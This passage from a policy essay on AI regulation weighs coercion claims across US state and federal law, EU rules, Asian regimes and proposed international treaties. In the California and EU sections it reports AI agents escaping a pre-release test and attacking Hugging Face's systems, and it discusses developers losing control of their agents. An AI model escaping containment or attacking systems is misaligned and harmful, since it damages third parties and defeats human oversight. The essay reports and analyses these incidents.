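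The Justice Department may have avoided challenging the frontier laws because it had a poor chance of winning under *Ross*, or because the companies it would be helping had endorsed some of those laws. The threat of a lawsuit can still influence a legislature. Three weeks after the department intervened in Colorado, the state cut its law back to a duty to give notice, although it had already postponed the original law twice and xAI's lawsuit was also pending.

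In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state AI laws. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the June draft of the Great American AI Act as the latest attempt at preemption and said it would need a bipartisan compromise to succeed. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

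On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That would protect residents of strict states, but it wouldn't give companies the single national rule they want. Somebody would also have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires faster reports and the federal law requires more detailed ones. Democrats take over the House in January, so a federal law that weakens California's rules looks less likely than it did in 2025.

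### Can Washington coerce a state?

States complain of coercion too. In MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, says that without action by Congress the president can't "punish states for adopting laws he doesn't like". He promised to sue if the administration withdrew Colorado's funds.

The leading case on federal pressure on states is *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its existing Medicaid money. Seven justices found this unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head" because the money at stake was more than 10% of a typical state's budget. He also worried that voters would blame state officials for a choice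 the federal government had made.

Roberts contrasted this with *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway funds if the state allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one per cent of its budget. The Court has never said exactly where pressure becomes coercion, so a judge would probably compare the broadband money with these two cases.

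| Condition | How much a state could lose | Was it already the state's money? | How it related to the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the drinking age (*Dole*, upheld) | Under 0.5% of South Dakota's budget | The state received highway money every year | Both concerned road safety |
| Expand Medicaid (*Sebelius*, struck down) | Over 10% of a typical state's budget | Yes, the states had relied on it for decades | Both concerned health care, but Roberts considered the expansion a new programme |
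| Suspend AI rules (Senate proposal, 2025) | A share of $500 million, or more if the critics were right | No for the new money, yes for the rest | Weakly, since AI services need fast networks |
| Have no "onerous" AI law (December 2025 order) | A share of roughly $20 billion | The government had allocated it in 2023 but hadn't released it all | Weakly, for the same reason |

The order targeted "non-deployment" funds, the money a state has left after paying to build its broadband networks. California's total broadband allocation was about $1.9 billion, or roughly 0.6% of one year's state spending, and the non-deployment part was smaller. By size alone, the threat to California is much closer to *Dole* than to *Sebelius*. A small rural state with a large grant would have a stronger claim of coercion.

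The timing helps the states more. Refusing new money to a state that regulates AI is like offering a developer a new government contract only if it agrees to an audit. Taking back money already allocated is closer to cancelling a contract halfway through. But an allocation isn't a payment, and the administration can say that states always needed its approval to spend the remainder.

The connection between broadband grants and AI is weak. People use broadband for chatbots, but also for banking and television, and a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't make it harder to lay a cable. If this connection were enough, the federal government could use broadband grants to control almost any state law about the internet.

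Weiser's point about Congress is probably stronger than the coercion claim. In *Dole* and *Sebelius*, Congress had written the conditions. But it created the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws, and a president generally can't add a condition that Congress didn't authorise. A state could win on that ground even if the sum were too small to coerce it. The Senate's 2025 proposal would have avoided this problem, because Congress would have written the condition itself.

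### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom responded to the summer's break-ins by asking for much stronger state powers, including some from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September he told two state agencies to recommend outside evaluators, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. He released their recommendations on 18 November.

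California would set minimum safety standards instead of letting each company write its own, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Independent evaluators would test models throughout training, development and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license the evaluators and might assign them to companies, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

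In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Wiblin describes two changes that go well beyond SB 53. A company would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count. It would also have to prove that it complied with the standards, and a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did. The state could also limit how much computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems.

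The most coercive part of California's proposal is the emergency power, which would let officials order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The option to seek a suspension would give a developer earlier access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would.

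The shutdown power would make the national-reach objection much stronger. California could order a company to block only Californian users, and a company can check a user's location more easily than their nationality. But if a model is attacking computers on its own, blocking users in California won't stop it. To protect its residents, California may have to shut the model down for everybody.

Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to act quickly and said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Wiblin notes that Becerra didn't mention the limit on AI research when he welcomed the report. Bullock called the report "excellent", and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature. These comments come from Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*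 (2026), which drew on the governor's own press releases, so they are poor evidence of how others responded to the proposals.

None of this is law, and legislators don't return to Sacramento until 7 December. Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects companies to challenge any resulting law as a violation of free speech or due process, or as an attempt to regulate beyond California's borders. He also points out that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. A law passed in a special session could take effect sooner, about three months after the session ended.

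Business Today's *Panic button* quotes Newsom as saying that California's policy "should be the national baseline". He also asked Congress to adopt the framework or use it as a minimum. Asking Congress to copy a law isn't coercion, but these statements give opponents some help because they make it hard for Newsom to claim that he is concerned only with Californians.

Federal officials and the states now make nearly the same accusation against each other, with each side describing its own compulsion as protection and the other's as coercion. Bondi's memorandum presented her task force as protecting companies' freedom to innovate from burdensome state rules. Weiser sees the same policy as punishment for states that protect children from chatbots and consumers from fraud. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog,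 Schneier on Security, asks readers whether they care more about a few companies' freedom to profit from AI or their own freedom to demand protection from it. A Texan who loses a useful model because of a California order could reasonably say that this choice leaves out his freedom. Both sides' descriptions can be accurate, because a government can protect some people by coercing others.

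## The objection in Europe, Asia and international talks

The European Union has less reason to argue about which government should write the rules, because the AI Act covers all 27 member countries and the European Commission enforces the Act's rules for frontier models. Developers there complain mostly that the rules cost too much and that the Commission asks for more than the law requires. The strongest objections about force are to a worldwide limit on AI development, which doesn't exist yet.

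### The European code of practice

The AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to test it and reduce its risks, but doesn't specify which tests are enough. Independent experts therefore wrote a code of practice with more detailed measures, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of general-purpose AI, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that there are 5 to 15 such companies worldwide.

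Companies can choose whether to sign the code and can withdraw at any time, but they must comply with the Act either way. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the code, and the European Commission says it will focus on checking that signatories do so. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount of a fine.

About 26 companies had signed the EU's AI code by August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta or any Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. It supported the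 safety chapter but called other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation. Google signed the code despite similar worries.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code on 18 July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code creates legal uncertainty for developers and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He predicted that this overreach would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that build on it (City AM, *Meta*). According to TipRanks, he also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act.

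Kaplan's argument was mostly about competitiveness. He didn't say the EU had no right to compel Meta, and Meta still has to obey the Act. His complaint about scope is closer to the coercion objection, because if he is right, officials were using a voluntary document to obtain things that legislators never required.

### Is signing voluntary?

A company that rejects the code must tell the European Commission's AI Office what it does instead and explain how this satisfies the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. The Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

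Whether the extra scrutiny is a threat depends on the reason for it. The Commission says it will know less about what companies that don't sign are doing. If this is the real reason, the Commission is giving a warning, and a developer that voluntarily sent equally detailed documents should face no more questions than a signatory. If it faced more, the Commission would be punishing it for refusing to sign.

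Suppose a developer can comply with the AI Act by signing the code, which costs €10 million, or by using its own method, which costs €12 million plus €3 million to answer the Commission's questions. Without the code, every developer would pay €15 million. With it, those that sign pay €10 million and those that refuse still pay €15 million, so the code is an offer that makes nobody worse off. It would become a threat if the Commission raised the cost of refusing to €20 million to get more signatures.

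The Commission appears not to have penalised Meta for refusing to sign, which is some evidence that companies have a real choice. On Wertheimer's account of coercion, a company with a reasonable alternative isn't coerced. So signing looks voluntary for a company of Meta's size, and the compulsion comes from the Act. A small developer that can't afford its own lawyers has less of a choice.

But Kaplan's complaint about scope has some support. CSIS says that the text of the AI Act doesn't require third-party evaluations, whereas the code usually does for the most advanced models. Yet in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission enforces that view, Meta will have to follow part of a code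 it declined to sign. The Commission could plausibly reply that the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that the best evaluations now involve outsiders, but a developer couldn't have been sure of that reading from the text.

### The Commission starts asking questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and used it later that month to send its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler describes the Commission's earlier supervision as very cooperative.

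Some of the requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor a model after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The second group fits the Commission's explanation that it questions companies more when it knows less about them. It also means that companies that didn't join the informal talks could get a formal request, though this was only a letter asking how they were obeying the law.

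On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins, although both companies had signed the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that the companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing.

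The Commission may have less power over such incidents than its questions suggest. The lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that the Act mostly doesn't cover internal research models or tests before a product reaches the market, according to a summary of Huijts's article. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from such a test. A developer could fairly object if the Commission fined it for conduct outside the Act, but the Commission could much more easily justify asking how the developer secures its models.

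Virkkunen said the Commission always begins by requesting information and could then investigate. No fine appears to have followed by early December. Some campaigners think the Commission is too gentle. Uuk describes an open letter calling for it to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market, and to check companies' claims instead of relying on them.

cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports Virkkunen's own view that a company that says its system is very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Huang had said nearly the same while arguing against new laws, whereas she already has a law with which to restrict the product.

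### Washington's complaints about European rules

The US government has criticised European digital rules more harshly than most developers have. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory towards American companies. His main targets were taxes and laws about online platforms and markets, not frontier safety duties.

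The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity in its territory, and that its rules don't depend on where a company comes from. The rules fall heavily on American companies because they build most of the leading models. But the French company Mistral AI has the same duties if its models qualify, and an American developer that can't accept the rules can stop selling in Europe.

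Trump's threat was itself an attempt at coercion by most definitions, since he proposed to make European countries worse off unless they changed their laws. The EU later postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, but the duties for frontier models stayed in force. European companies had also asked for a delay, so it's hard to say how much the American pressure mattered.

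### South Korea, Japan, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a developer whose system passes a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it wouldn't impose fines for at least the first year. Korean startups complained about vague wording and the cost of compliance, while civil-society groups thought the law protected people too little. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but the ministry can also order it to correct or suspend a practice that breaks the law.

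The law Japan passed in May 2025 to promote AI contains no penalties. It gives businesses a duty to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and offer guidance. This could have become a form of jawboning, because Japanese officials have long used "administrative guidance" to steer companies without legal orders. But Article 32 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act forbids officials from treating a company worse for ignoring their guidance. Some officials have surely found ways around the ban, but the June shutdown of Anthropic's models shows why an American developer might want similar protection.

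China is the strictest of the four about releasing a product. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators test a chatbot before the public can use it, so filing is close to prior approval. The measures also require output to uphold "core socialist values", so China's rules combine product safety with the political control of speech that American opponents fear. The measures don't apply to research that a company keeps from the public, so they do little to limit the training of a dangerous model.

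The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want common international safeguards before they introduce one. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) describes a government that can't agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants developers to report incidents quickly and independent experts to check how they manage risks, but for now he is only asking companies to be transparent.

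| Country | Main rule for frontier developers | What can happen to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks above a computing threshold, and report the results | A correction or suspension order, and a fine of up to about $20,000 |
| Japan | Cooperate with government policy | Investigation and guidance, but no penalty |
| China | Pass an assessment and file the algorithm before offering an influential public service | The service can't launch, or regulators can suspend it |
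| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | Nothing, unless it breaks a general law |

In Korea, Japan and Britain, the public argument has mostly been about cost, competitiveness and whether to act before other countries do. Companies there may still think a rule is coercive, but they have usually chosen arguments that appeal to governments hoping for investment. In China, developers' silence about coercion is much weaker evidence that they accept the rules, because a company would take a serious risk by publicly accusing the state of coercing it.

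### Bostrom's urn and Thiel's world state

One country's law can't stop a developer elsewhere from building a dangerous model. Some people conclude that governments need a worldwide limit, but others think the force needed to maintain such a limit would be worse than the danger.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for worldwide control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He gave the example of a world where anybody can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but nobody knew that before scientists investigated.

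A few malicious people would be enough to cause disaster in such a world. Suppose a million people could each build a weapon that ends civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 63%. Punishing the culprit afterwards would be useless, so Bostrom thought a society in this position would need to prevent nearly every attempt. It would also need effective global governance, because a country that policed its own people perfectly could still be destroyed from abroad.

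Bostrom described what very thorough prevention might look like. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software would watch for suspicious behaviour, and officers would intervene when it found some. He was discussing what would be necessary if a sufficiently dangerous technology appeared, not recommending that the system be built now, and he warned that it could help a tyranny.

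Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears a world government more than the risks it would be meant to prevent. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he said that people usually propose a world government in response to existential risks, and that for AI this would mean controlling every computer and recording every keystroke. He put this in religious terms, suggesting that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon.

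Thiel's argument doesn't depend on the theology. People can flee a bad national government, and other countries can oppose it or govern better. A world state would leave no other country to flee to, and none to oppose it or govern better, so its mistakes might be permanent. Officials with the power to inspect every computer for dangerous AI could also use it to find dissidents, long after the original danger had passed. The warning about surveillance is odd coming from a co-founder of Palantir, which sells software to intelligence agencies, but it could still be right.

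Thiel and Bostrom both think that complete prevention would require enormous power, but they differ on which catastrophe is more likely. If a technology carried a 10% chance of extinction and a world state carried a 2% chance of permanent tyranny, most people would accept the world state, but most would refuse it if the probabilities were reversed. Nobody can estimate either probability well, and considering only one of them makes the choice seem much easier than it is.

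Bostrom's argument also applies less directly to frontier AI than to the homemade bombs he imagines. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so inspectors could monitor data centres rather than individuals. The argument becomes stronger if anyone can download a dangerous model, or if better methods let people train one on a few chips.

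### A treaty with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a detailed treaty proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is one hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Many existing models were trained with more computation than that, but people could keep using them.

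Under the treaty, governments would have to locate AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored facilities. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them running constantly would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors could therefore mostly ignore smaller clusters, but a university department with 20 such chips would be covered.

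The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable or makes the ban harder to verify. Enforcing this would be more difficult to reconcile with a free society than counting chips, because a researcher can come up with a banned idea at home. Governments might need to question scientists, protect informants and watch for secret projects to find out who is working on what. If a country broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty and tried to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", which could include military force.

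MIRI acknowledges that its proposal needs coercion, and the proposal is a good test of Thiel's claim. National governments would keep their armies and their other laws, so it wouldn't create a world state. But it would need far more surveillance and force than SB 53 or the AI Act, and the surveillance would probably grow. If better methods tripled what a developer could achieve with the same computing power each year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations could do what takes 8 × 10^25 today. The ceiling would have to fall to keep its effect, and inspectors would have to check ever smaller clusters.

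*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, proposed something narrower than a worldwide ban of this kind. Slowing the most advanced development should require less intrusion than stopping it. A developer would need about 29,000 H100 chips to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Inspectors enforcing a limit at that level could concentrate on very large data centres, which are hard to hide, although a developer determined to cheat could split the work between several sites. A developer would also gain less by evading a short delay, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei discusses, than by secretly breaking a permanent ban.

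Arms control is the best counterexample to the claim that any international limit requires a world state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors have visited private chemical plants since the 1990s, and the organisation that sends them has no police or army. The American and Soviet governments inspected each other's missile sites after 1987 while they were still enemies. Countries accepted these inspections in exchange for the same access to their rivals, which is Hardin's mutual coercion applied to states.

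Arms control treaties have also failed badly. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspection system. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, so states may use force even when a treaty doesn't provide for it. Missiles are also easier to count than copies of an AI model. This history gives good reason to think that governments can limit a dangerous technology without merging into one state, but little reason to think they can do it without threatening anybody.

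### Rivals who don't obey

Opponents of domestic rules often say a country that restrains its own companies only helps its rivals. Scott Kupor, who directs the US government's personnel office and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, made this argument on CNBC on 12 October 2026. MeriTalk quotes him as saying there is "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would keep advancing AI if America slowed down.

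This is more a claim that the coercion wouldn't work than a complaint about coercion itself. That matters because supporters justify compulsion by the protection it gives third parties. If an American law heavily burdened American developers but left everyone in just as much danger from a Chinese model, that justification would fail.

A rule can reduce risk without binding everybody. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each create a 1% chance of catastrophe this year, for a total of about 2%. If a law stops the American company, the risk falls to 1%. If the Chinese company then hurries and its risk rises to 1.5%, the total is still lower than before. The law backfires only if the rival's risk more than doubles or if the rival's lead creates a different danger, such as military domination. Many American officials fear the second possibility, which this calculation of accident risk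 doesn't include.

The objection is also much stronger against some rules than others. A law that delayed every new American model by six months could end the country's lead. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, almost matched its leading American rivals. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an attack takes very little time by comparison. Kupor wants developers to test models before release and notify the government of problems, and he discussed outside audits that officials could verify and enforce. He objects to slowing down but seems willing to make other measures mandatory.

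Domestic rules can sometimes bind foreign companies. In August the Commission also sent requests for information to Chinese companies, according to the Arabic news site Arab 48. A foreign developer that wants European customers has a reason to answer. The EU has no such leverage over a model that a foreign army uses in secret, and it would struggle to control one that people download from abroad. For commercial products, domestic rules therefore reach further than the rival-state objection suggests, but not for the military systems that worry officials most.

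### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

An agreement between the United States and China would answer much of the rival-state objection, and the two governments have started to talk. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to the White House's account in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also planned a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

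Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two governments should use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, and keep human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims would limit how powerful a model either country may build. The dialogue could still help, because a government that sees a rogue agent attacking its networks needs to find out quickly whether the other government sent it.

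Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. China's Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no specific military promise. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

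The American and Chinese governments continue to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and Beijing objected. Both governments rejected Amodei's September essay calling for slower development. Trump dismissed its warnings as "a hoax", and the Chinese authorities called it "fearmongering".

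The US and Chinese armed forces have more practice at such talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held talks about crisis communication on 2 and 3 November and about unsafe military encounters later that month. It also reports that Trump and Xi were expected to meet within days for the fourth time in 2026.

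Other governments want an agreement that includes more countries. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the American midterms, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. According to *Politico*, as retold by the Greek site enikos.gr, Burnham needs American and Chinese support for his compact, but the American administration resists international regulation. He takes over the G20 presidency in Miami later in December and will probably begin with private talks. Nobody has yet agreed to a rule that would let a foreign inspector enter a developer's data centre, so both the force that Thiel fears and the verified limit that could reassure Kupor remain hypothetical.
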